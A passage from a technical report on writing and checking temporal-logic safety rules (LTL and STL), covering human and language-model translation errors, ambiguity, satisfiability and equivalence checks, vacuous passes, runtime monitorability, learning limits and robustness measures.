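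Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether active learning would help. Their 55 participants each approved or rejected ten rules in a similar game. One group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot that satisfied the rule, either three winning paths to approve it or one losing path to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked that each path satisfied the rule.

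The group that drew nothing scored 62%. The groups that drew paths scored 66% without the software check and 67% with it, and these differences were not significant. Guessing would give 50%, so the overall score of 65% isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Drawing paths took people about twice as long. Without the software check, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. Correct paths didn't guarantee a correct answer either, because three winning paths that satisfy a rule can't show that no losing path does. People who wrongly approved a rule that allowed the robot to lose had often drawn winning paths that satisfied it.

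These experiments are good evidence against approving a rule just because someone has read it and found nothing wrong. They are weaker evidence about engineers with tools. Most participants were new to both the logic and the game, and had a single session to learn them. A computer could also have answered the question directly, given a second formula for "blue wins", by searching for a plan that satisfies the rule but violates that formula. Similarly, the 2022 survey asked one group of students to check only the syntax of their formulas, although the students had used software that could also check the meaning.

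Real projects are also harder because the rules are often longer and there may be no formula for "complete the task safely". Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real-world robot validation.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people without training in logic could use an interface to write finite-trace LTL queries about an agent's behaviour, although some had trouble with parts of the syntax. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor built around common misconceptions. Neither paper measures how often engineers using their usual tools approve a wrong safety rule.

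### One sentence, several correct formulas

Sometimes two people write different formulas because the English sentence has two meanings. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use this instruction: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The last three words may apply only to reaching C, or to the whole task:

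F[0,10] B or (F[0,10] C and G[0,10] not A),

F[0,10](B or C) and G[0,10] not A.

A robot that cuts through A on its way to B satisfies the first formula and breaks the second. Both formulas require a robot that goes to C to avoid A for the full ten seconds, even if it arrives after three seconds. In at least one other reading, the robot only has to avoid A on the way, and the rule is (not A) U[0,10] (B or C).

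Fushimi and colleagues' program analyses the grammar of a sentence, keeps several possible structures and turns each into an STL formula. It then merges duplicates and ranks the remaining formulas. They suggest showing users a possible path for each formula, so users can choose between behaviours instead of formulas. The method so far covers a small vocabulary, such as "reach", "avoid" and "while".

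Other sentences are ambiguous about time or about the scope of a "not". The table lists examples from *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), each with a trace that satisfies one reading and violates the other.

| Sentence | One reading | Another reading | A trace that keeps only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is followed by a grant. | G(request → X grant) | G(request → XF grant) | One request, then a grant two steps later: keeps only the second |
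| After p, always q. | G(p → G q) | G(p → XG q) | p without q at step 0, then q forever: keeps only the second |
| The system shall eventually reach a safe state. | F safe | GF safe | Safe once, then unsafe forever: keeps only the first |
| Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually. | G(not(a and b) → F c) | G((not a and not b) → F c) | a without b forever, and never c: keeps only the second |

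An ambiguity can also hide behind an ordinary mistake. In a talk about their tutor, Prasad and colleagues use the sentence "The blue light turns on exactly once". A tempting formula is F(blue and XG(not blue)), but a light that goes on, off, on and then off forever satisfies it. The formula requires a last blue step and places no condition on the steps before it. Their correct version is

(not blue) U (blue and XG(not blue)).

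This excludes any earlier blue step. It also rejects a light that comes on once and stays on for three steps, because the formula counts steps at which the light is on, while "turns on" describes a change. Many people would say that light had turned on exactly once. In the 2022 survey, Greenman and colleagues similarly found that some people took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off at first.

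### Language models as translators

A language model can write a formula from an English requirement in seconds. To score its output, researchers have to decide when two formulas count as the same. Comparing the text is too strict, because F x and not G(not x) look different but mean the same thing. A program can test logical equivalence instead, but only if both formulas use the same propositions.

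*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers a related logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. A correct translation may use different names from the reference formula, so the paper uses a second language model to judge whether the two have the same meaning. This solves the naming problem, but the second model can also make mistakes.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) judged formulas by hand. They took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times, which produced 450 formulas. They gave the models two worked examples but no special training for the task.

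| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The single-attempt column matters more in practice, because picking the right formula out of five requires understanding LTL. The top two models differ by about one formula out of 75. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced the strongest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the table, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

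The model's most frequent error was leaving out part of the requirement, which it did 32 times. In 29 cases, it defined a proposition badly, for example by combining several conditions into one. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

Two requirements produced about two-fifths of all the wrong formulas. One allows a manual override except during two special conditions, known as EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer was

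G((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) → X override allowed).

This requires the system to allow an override when neither condition is active. It doesn't forbid an override when either is active, because the left side of the implication is then false, which makes the whole implication true. The missing part is G((EMCON or HERO) → not override allowed). Under the other difficult requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and the others may only listen. Many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

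A company that can't send its requirements to an outside service may need a model that runs on its own computers. Andresel and colleagues tested four small open models on 70 requirements, and counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, got 68.5% right unaided, and 78.6% when given worked examples similar to the requirement, software that steered it towards valid syntax, and error messages from a parser. Alibaba has since released newer generations of Qwen.

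Writing a syntactically valid formula is much easier than writing one that means what was intended. With all the aids switched on, Mistral-7B produced valid formulas 92.8% of the time but correct ones only 38.5%.

On a second set of 36 difficult sentences, Qwen scored 75% when the library of worked examples included sentences with the same structure as some of the test sentences, and 50% when Andresel and colleagues removed those examples. Some of the remaining errors were plausible readings of ambiguous sentences, and counting these as correct raised the 50% to 63.9%. The 75% score may still be relevant to a company whose requirements follow the same few patterns.

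In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) worked with over 200,000 requirements from 13 fields. They trained an older model, Flan-T5-XL, partly by rewarding formulas that passed automatic checks, which rejected any formula satisfied by every trace or by none. Of the system's outputs, 86% passed these checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. More than half of the outputs therefore passed the checks but were not equivalent to the reference.

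For STL, a common alternative is to measure how well the robot performs. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses vision-language models to turn instructions into STL formulas, then uses the formulas to control and monitor a robot arm. The system completed tasks safely in 80% of trials on a benchmark with 49 combinations of task and constraint. This is useful evidence about the whole system, but a robot can succeed with a wrong formula if the situation that would expose the error doesn't arise.

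### Structured English

Another approach is to restrict the English. FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts requirements in a structured language, FRETish, whose sentences have fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response. For example:

when leaning, the robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy upright.

"When leaning" is the condition, "the robot" is the component, "within 2 seconds" is the timing and "upright" is the response. The scope, which could restrict the rule to one operating mode, is empty here, so the rule covers the whole run.

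FRET translates such sentences into metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time windows. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, it produces formulas about the past as well as the future and passes them to other programs for analysis. One analysis tests whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy them whatever its environment does. This is stricter than requiring that some trace satisfy them. For example, "The robot never falls" holds on many traces but is not realizable unless pushes on the robot are limited.

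The fixed sentence forms prevent many ambiguities, but writers have to learn what each form means. "When leaning, sound the alarm" could mean one beep when the lean starts or a continuous alarm until it ends. In a structured language, the sentence can have only one meaning, and a writer who expects the other will get the wrong formula without any warning.

Requirements written with simple keywords still need brackets to show how their parts are grouped. Quansah and Bonnah's system first translates requirements into an intermediate language with phrases such as "always" and "in the next state", which a program then converts to LTL. Their published conversion rules have no brackets, so "not (p and q)" and "(not p) and q" both become "not p and q". Their software presumably handles this somehow, since they report converting 15 million formulas into the language and back without changing their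 meaning.

Structured English is probably more useful for writing rules than for approving them. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, replacing the symbols with English words didn't significantly improve people's judgement of what a rule allowed.

### Trying the formula on example traces

Since people judge single traces more reliably than they write formulas, example traces are a good first check. The tester should decide which examples ought to pass before running the formula on them. Take the balancing robot's recovery rule with the two-second deadline:

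G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)).

The four traces below have a sample every half second from 0 to 4 seconds. The first is the usual balancing trace and the others are invented. We assume that each robot stays at its last tilt after 4 seconds.

| Trace | Tilt (degrees) | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 5, 12, 24, 38, 30, 14, 6, 3, 2 | yes |
| Slow recovery | 24, 38, 36, 32, 28, 22, 16, 12, 9 | no |
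| No lean | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | yes |
| Second lean | 24, 8, 5, 24, 30, 35, 40, 42, 44 | no |

The correct formula gives all four expected verdicts. The next table shows the verdicts that four wrong versions give on the same traces, with the wrong verdicts in bold.

| Wrong version | Recovery | Slow recovery | No lean | Second lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G left out: tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10) | pass | fail | pass | **pass** |
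| Deadline left out: G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F(tilt ≤ 10)) | pass | **pass** | pass | fail |
| Condition left out: G[0,2] F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10) | **fail** | fail | pass | fail |
| "And" instead of "if": G[0,2](tilt > 20 and F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)) | **fail** | fail | **fail** | fail |

Each of the first three errors shows up on only one trace. The trace with a second lean reveals the missing G, which was the most common mistake in the 2022 survey, and the ordinary recovery reveals the missing condition. The formula without that condition rejects the recovery because the tilt is 12 degrees at half a second, which is not yet a lean, and doesn't come down to 10 within the next two seconds.

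Useful examples differ in one respect, such as whether the system recovers just before or just after the deadline. The tester should also include a trace for each reading of an ambiguous sentence. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a framework for learning formulas through questions that distinguish between candidates. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a tool that shows users such traces to help them settle what they meant.

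### Checking satisfiability and equivalence

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. For LTL, a program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable and, if it is, produce such a trace. The tester should also check the negation, because if the negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is true on every trace and can't detect a violation.

The program's answer can surprise even experts. Any trace on which the red light is off at step 0 satisfies G(red) U (not red), because the definition of U given earlier allows the right side to hold immediately. Yet Greenman and colleagues (2022) list this formula as a common mistake and say that no trace satisfies it.

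The formula not G epoxy passes both checks, because some traces satisfy it and others don't. To find the problem, the tester has to add what is known about the system. The robot starts off the epoxy, so the rule can fail only on a trace that satisfies

(not epoxy) and G epoxy.

No trace does, so this robot can never break the rule. This is a strong sign that the formula is wrong.

Requirements also need checking together. Andresel and colleagues illustrate this with three requirements: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The first two are compatible because a run without requests satisfies both, but adding the third makes the set unsatisfiable.

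When the second requirement was reworded as "no request shall be granted", the language model translated it as G(not request), which means "there are no requests". The checker again reported a conflict, but this time between that formula and "some request will be made", which exposed the translation error. With other wordings, one version of the system joined the three formulas with "or" instead of "and". A satisfiability check wouldn't detect this error, because a trace would need to satisfy only one of the three formulas.

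Rephrasing gives a further check. The recovery rule can also be expressed as a ban: it must never happen that the robot leans and then stays above 10 degrees for two seconds. In STL this is

not F[0,2](tilt > 20 and G[0,2](tilt > 10)).

One way to check a formula is to write a second formula for the same rule and test whether the two are equivalent. Ideally, a second person writes it without seeing the first. For two LTL formulas φ and ψ, a program such as Spot can test whether "φ and not ψ" and "ψ and not φ" are both unsatisfiable. If either is satisfiable, the program can produce a trace that satisfies only one of the formulas, and the two people can discuss whether the rule should allow it. For example, a robot that starts in the lab, crosses the epoxy once and returns satisfies not G epoxy but violates G(not epoxy). Most people could say immediately whether that was acceptable.

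No method for checking whether two STL formulas are equivalent works in every case for continuous signals, so the tester may have to compare the formulas on many traces. A single disagreement proves that they aren't equivalent, but if they agree on every trace tried, they could still differ on another.

Agreement also doesn't show that either formula is right. Without any aids, Qwen translated both "every message is eventually delivered" and "every message will sooner or later be delivered" as G(F delivered). This requires deliveries to keep happening forever, even if nobody sends a message.

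### Vacuous passes and useless systems

A pass is vacuous when a run satisfies a rule only because the situation the rule covers never arose. The robot that stays at 2 degrees passes the recovery rule vacuously. It should pass, since it did nothing wrong, but its run gives no evidence about whether it can recover.

A companion formula identifies these runs. For the recovery rule, it is F[0,2](tilt > 20), which is true if the robot leaned at all during the relevant period. Suppose 100 runs pass the recovery rule and only three of them satisfy the companion formula. The tester should then report that the robot recovered in all three runs in which it leaned, because "100 out of 100 passed" would be true but misleading.

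If the companion formula is false on every run, the cause may be tests that are too mild, a threshold that is too high, a fault in the labelling, or a misspelt proposition that the labelling function never sets to true. For example, if the labelling function uses the name "charger" instead of "recharge", then G(recharge → not moving) passes on every run, including runs in which the robot moves with the charging cable attached.

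Even a rule without a condition can be too easy to satisfy. A robot that never leaves its cradle is useless, but it never falls, so it satisfies both G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45) and the recovery rule. The tester should check whether a system that does nothing would satisfy the complete set of rules. If it would, the set needs a rule that requires the system to do something, such as F[0,10](distance from cradle ≥ 1), which requires the robot to move at least a metre from its cradle within ten seconds.

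The opposite exercise is to imagine a system that tries to cause trouble while keeping every rule. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants, for example, imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the opponent to catch it. A troublesome balancing robot could swing out to 44 degrees and back to 10 every second and a half. It would never fall, it would recover from every lean in time, and it could still travel a metre from its cradle. If the owner wouldn't accept that robot, the rules need a lower tilt limit or a limit on total leaning time.

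## What a finite run can settle

Testing cannot confirm some rules, even when they express exactly what their author intended. LTL evaluates G(not fallen) on an infinite run, but every recording is finite, and a robot that has balanced for an hour may fall a minute later. Testing cannot refute certain other rules, and there are some it can neither confirm nor refute. A tester can tell which case applies from the formula before running any tests.

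### Safety and liveness

A finite run is a bad prefix for a rule if every infinite continuation of it breaks the rule. For G(not fallen), any recording that contains a fall is a bad prefix, because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the fall. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions of two kinds of rule. The notation αβ means a finite run α followed by an infinite continuation β.

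- P is a safety property if every infinite run that breaks P begins with a bad prefix, meaning a finite run α such that αβ breaks P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, meaning that for every finite run α there is some β such that αβ keeps P.

G(not fallen) is a safety property. F upright is a liveness property because someone could still pick the robot up, however long it has lain on the floor. GF charger is also a liveness property, although a single visit to the charger doesn't satisfy it.

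Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, (not fallen) U docked requires the robot to reach its dock without falling first. A robot that falls before docking has broken the rule for good, so the rule isn't a liveness property. A robot that stands still forever also breaks the rule, but no finite recording can show that it will never move, so the rule isn't a safety property either.

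Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The docking rule splits into

((not fallen) W docked) and F docked.

As in the invoice agent's rules, weak until covers what must not happen too early, and F covers what must happen eventually.

To prove this for any property P, let S contain every run that has no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property, and it includes every run that keeps P. Let L contain every run that keeps P and every run outside S. The runs in both S and L are then exactly those that keep P. L is a liveness property because every finite run α has a continuation in L. If α is a bad prefix, all its continuations lie outside S, and if it isn't, some continuation keeps P.

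Alpern and Schneider also proved that any rule is the conjunction of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states. For example, if the robot has a lamp, G(not fallen) is equivalent to the conjunction of these two rules:

G(not fallen) or FG lamp,

G(not fallen) or FG(not lamp).

After a fall, the robot can still satisfy the first rule by leaving its lamp on forever, or the second by leaving it off forever, but it can't do both. A monitor that checks the two formulas separately will never report a violation, even though the two together are already violated. The rules are contrived, but the example is a reason to monitor a set of rules jointly as well as one at a time.

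### Three verdicts

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines a version of LTL for recordings that may continue. A finite run gets the verdict "true" if every infinite continuation keeps the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. These verdicts correspond to "kept", "broken" and "undecided" in this report, and the first two are final.

| Rule | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
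|---|---|---|
| G(not fallen) | Yes, by a fall | No |
| F upright | No | Yes, by getting upright |
| (not fallen) U docked | Yes, by a fall before docking | Yes, by docking first |
| GF upright | No | No |
| FG upright | No | No |
| upright or X upright | Yes, within two steps | Yes, within two steps |

F upright is a guarantee property, meaning that whenever a run satisfies it, a finite initial part of the run is enough to show this. No finite recording can settle GF upright, because after the recording ends the robot could stay upright forever, which would satisfy the rule, or fall and stay down, which would violate it.

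Some model-checking methods look for a return to an earlier state, because the system could then repeat the same loop forever. Bauer and colleagues point out that a recording usually contains only a few variables of interest and not the complete state. Such a recording can't confirm GF upright this way. A robot at 12 degrees may be falling or recovering, so seeing 12 degrees twice doesn't establish a loop.

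Their method turns a formula into a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and gives a final verdict as early as possible. They tried it on the LTL formulas behind Dwyer and colleagues' pattern catalogue, and almost every resulting monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

The verdicts on a formula's parts don't determine the verdict on the whole formula. Before the first step, F upright and F(not upright) are both undecided, but "F upright or F(not upright)" is already certain, because the robot must be one or the other. "F upright or F charger" also has two undecided parts, but it is itself undecided. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the three-valued logic can't be defined one operator at a time.

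Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, showed that such a definition exists. They give each formula a set of runs that establish it and a set of runs that refute it, instead of a single verdict. The sets for a compound formula can then be built from the sets for its parts. All their proofs were checked by a proof assistant.

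They also proved the correctness of formula progression, a common monitoring technique that rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, F upright becomes "true" once the robot is upright and otherwise stays F upright. The proof assumes that the program recognises every formula that is always true or always false. This check can be slow, so practical monitors often use a simpler one, which still gives correct verdicts but sometimes gives them late. For example, such a monitor might report "(X upright) or (X not upright)" as undecided until the next step arrives, although the formula can't fail.

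### When monitoring is worthwhile

A monitor can sometimes stop because no verdict will ever come. The rule (X tested) or GF charger is satisfied if the self-test is complete at step 1 or the system returns to the charger infinitely often. If the self-test is complete at step 1, the run satisfies the rule. If it isn't, the verdict depends only on GF charger, which no finite recording can settle. A finite run after which no verdict is possible is called an ugly prefix.

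*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) compares several definitions of a monitorable rule. The weakest requires only that some finite run settle the rule, and the self-test rule meets it. The self-test rule fails Bauer and colleagues' definition, which allows no ugly prefixes. Every safety property meets Bauer and colleagues' definition, as does every guarantee property and every combination of the two using "and" and "or". The response rule G(leaning → F upright) fails even the weakest definition.

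If a rule meets Bauer and colleagues' definition, a verdict always remains possible but may never arrive. G(not fallen) meets the definition, but if the robot never falls, the monitor will output "undecided" for as long as it runs. The strongest definition requires every infinite run to settle the rule after finitely many steps. Amjad and colleagues prove that the rules meeting this definition are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as "upright or X upright".

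These definitions allow any continuation, including ones the robot could never produce. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) instead define monitorability relative to a model of the system, and count only observations the model can produce. This can make more rules testable. Suppose that in the model, a fallen robot can't get up and nobody will help it. A fall before the robot has ever been upright then violates F upright. This verdict is only as reliable as the model, and would be wrong if someone did help the robot up.

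### When the end of the record counts as the end of the run

LTL on finite traces, usually written LTLf, treats the recording as the whole run. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines X and U as in ordinary LTL, except that the recording must include the step at which X φ needs φ, or φ U ψ needs ψ. G therefore covers the steps up to the last one recorded, and F requires its event to happen before the recording ends. Every rule gets a verdict of either kept or broken.

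The two logics disagree about the balancing robot. The rule "whenever the tilt exceeds 20 degrees, it eventually returns to 10" is

G(tilt > 20 → F(tilt ≤ 10)),

with the two comparisons as propositions. The table shows the verdict that each logic would give if the recording stopped at each sample.

| Recording stops at (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
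| Tilt (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Three-valued LTL | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| LTLf | kept | kept | broken | broken | broken | broken | kept | kept | kept |

On the full trace, LTLf gives "kept" because the 6-degree reading at 3 seconds comes after all three samples above 20 degrees. Three-valued LTL gives "undecided" because the robot could lean again at 5 seconds and never recover.

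The right choice depends on whether the run is over. If the invoice agent has finished its task and shut down, no later step can change the result, so LTLf gives the answer that the company wants. If the robot was still balancing when someone stopped the recorder, a verdict of "kept" applies only to the recording. Amjad and colleagues argue for the three-valued approach in monitoring because the system's behaviour continues after the observation ends.

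LTLf can also give surprising results at the last step. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after its battery runs low, G(low → X charge). If the battery runs low at the last recorded step, the robot breaks the rule because there is no next step to charge in. A weaker version of X, which is true at the last step, avoids this.

In LTLf, GF upright and FG upright both mean "upright at the last step". This affects RV-LTL, a four-valued logic that Bauer and colleagues proposed in other work. RV-LTL keeps the two final verdicts and replaces "undecided" with a provisional "presumably true" or "presumably false", taken from finite-trace LTL. In Amjad and colleagues' example, a light alternates between on and off, and the rule is GF on. The provisional verdict depends only on whether the recording stops while the light is on. A provisional verdict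 on this kind of rule shouldn't go into a test report as a pass or a failure.

The robot's response rule holds on an infinite run exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes satisfy the rule's LTLf version. The "broken" verdict between 1 and 2.5 seconds in the table therefore doesn't mean that the infinite run breaks the rule, as long as "kept" always returns. "Infinitely many prefixes" is one of four conditions that Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, use to build rules for infinite runs from LTLf formulas. The others require the formula to hold on every prefix, which gives a safety property, on at least one prefix, which gives a guarantee property, or on all but finitely many prefixes.

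### What a deadline changes

With a deadline, a finite run is enough to show that the response rule has been violated. If the deadline is two seconds, the bad prefix is a lean followed by two seconds in which the tilt never comes down to 10 degrees. If the rule also covers only leans within a limited period, a finite run can be enough to confirm it too.

| Rule | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
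|---|---|---|
| G(tilt > 20 → F(tilt ≤ 10)) | No | No |
| G(tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)) | Yes | No |
| G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)) | Yes | Yes, within 4 seconds |

However, a deadline makes a slightly late recovery count as a failure. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, the monitor would report a violation on the balancing trace at 2.5 seconds, when the tilt is 14 degrees. Half a second later the tilt is 6 degrees, but the verdict is final and is the same one a robot that never got up would receive.

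A longer deadline rejects fewer slow recoveries, but it accepts a robot that spends longer on the floor, and every test must run longer after the last lean. If nobody can justify a specific deadline, the tester can choose a generous one and report the recovery times with the verdicts. The version without a deadline is still useful in model checking, which can examine infinite runs of a model.

### Records that are too short or contain errors

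A rule with bounded windows can still be undecided if the recording is shorter than the rule's horizon, the length of recording that may be needed to decide it. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to a logic with clock times, and a tester can apply the same definition to STL. Some programs instead evaluate only the recorded samples. Suppose the balancing robot's recorder had stopped at 2.5 seconds.

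| Rule | Three verdicts | Existing samples only |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45) | undecided | kept |
| F[3,4](tilt ≤ 10) | undecided | broken |
| G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)) | undecided | broken |

The first row's pass depends on time that the trace did not record, as in the earlier test of G[3,4](tilt ≤ 10), where the trace was too short. The same convention reports a failure although the robot still had time to recover. Before relying on a monitoring tool, a tester can check which convention it follows by running it on a deliberately shortened trace.

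A short recording can still settle a rule. A fall at 1 second breaks the first rule. On the full balancing trace, the samples up to 3 seconds settle the third rule, although its horizon is 4 seconds. By then the period in which new leans count has ended, and the 6-degree reading at 3 seconds comes within two seconds of every sample above 20 degrees.

The test report should count undecided runs separately. Discarding them can make a robot look better than it is, because a run with a slow recovery is more likely to end before the monitor reaches a verdict.

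Even a final verdict depends on an accurate recording. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for studying monitors whose observations may be lost, repeated, swapped with a neighbour or replaced by a wrong value. It cites messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrived out of order, and gaps in drone data that caused false readings.

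The effect of an error in the log depends on the rule. Lost samples act like the gaps between samples discussed earlier, so a verdict of "broken" on G(not fallen) remains valid, as does a verdict of "kept" on F upright. Swapping two neighbouring samples does not change the verdict on either rule, but it can make the invoice agent appear to have paid before it received approval. A wrong value can invalidate the verdict on any of these rules.

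### Learning a rule from samples

A similar limit applies to systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment and improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. When the goal is an LTL formula, the program looks for the policy most likely to satisfy it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which formulas allow a program to guarantee a good policy from a finite number of samples.

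One standard for a learned policy is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth depends on a fixed number of initial steps. These are the rules that are both safety and guarantee properties, the same class that meets the strongest definition of monitorability. "Upright for 100 steps" is finitary. G upright, F goal and FG upright are not, although G upright is the natural way to express the goal of Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a program learns to balance a pole.

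The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, a robot has two control settings, A and B, and its goal is F docked. In the first environment, each step with A docks the robot with a small probability p, and each step with B topples it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. Always using the right setting eventually docks the robot with probability 1, while always using the wrong one never does.

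Until the robot docks or topples, the learner has no information about which environment it is in. The chance that N steps produce neither event is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case, any method of choosing a setting is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, the learner therefore needs (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this is 230 steps if p is 1 in 100, about 23,000 if p is 1 in 10,000, and about 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of steps chosen in advance is always enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms in such an environment, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

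A time limit removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 steps to dock and p is 1 in a million, even the right setting succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough to matter within 100 steps, a reasonable number of trials will reveal it. Long limits can still require many samples. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes that the number of samples needed by one earlier PAC algorithm grows with the horizon.

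The result concerns learning the best policy in an unknown environment. A tester can still put a confidence bound on how often a finished robot fails in four-second runs.

Later work restored guarantees for all of LTL by assuming more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume that the user knows how long the system takes to show its long-run behaviour. For a fixed policy, this is the number of steps T within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system enters a group of states it will never leave and visits each of them twice. Their algorithm uses the largest such T over the relevant policies. To encourage exploration, it treats actions it hasn't tried often enough as if they led to success.

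If T is unknown, the user can calculate an upper limit from the number of states n and the smallest nonzero transition probability q:

T ≤ 2n × log(ε/2) / log(1 − qⁿ).

With ε = 5% and q = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000 steps for three states but over 700 billion for ten. The true value may be far smaller, but someone who knows only q can't rely on that.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several other methods, which replace the LTL formula with a substitute objective that has adjustable parameters. The substitute has the same best policy as the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

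*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original objective but gives up the fixed number of samples. Its algorithm learns to reach a target state, and other researchers had already reduced learning for LTL in general to this problem. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It also halves the permitted error ε and failure probability δ at each stage. Once this assumption holds, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Since the values of δ have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and, from some stage on, every policy it learns is optimal.

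In Palasamudram and colleagues' experiments, optimal policies appeared quickly, but the stage at which the guarantee begins depends on the unknown probabilities. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption first holds at stage 10. A user who doesn't know that probability can't tell whether stage 10 is late enough.

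## Measuring how far a run is from breaking the rule

Robustness replaces the pass-or-fail verdict on a run with a number. The number is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if the run breaks it, and its absolute value grows with the margin.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) measures how far a signal would have to move, at the moment when it moves most, to change the verdict. This distance is hard to compute because it depends on the set of all signals that keep or break the rule, so the paper also gives an estimate that a program can calculate from the formula, one operator at a time. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restates the estimate for STL and adds a measure of timing. This version is still the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving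 Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

### The recursive definition

Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of the formula φ at time t. The definition has one line for each operator:

- ρ(μ ≥ 0, t) = μ(x(t)), the predicate's margin at time t.
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) is the larger of the two.
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b.
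- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the largest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times.
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = max over t″ of min(ρ(ψ, t″), the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t ≤ t′ < t″), where t″ runs from t + a to t + b.

For "until", the program scores each moment t″ at which ψ could end the wait. The score is the lowest value among the robustness of ψ at t″ and the robustness of φ at each moment before it. The robustness of the whole formula is the highest of these scores. Donzé and Maler point out that the ordinary verdict follows the same rules if true counts as +1 and false as −1.

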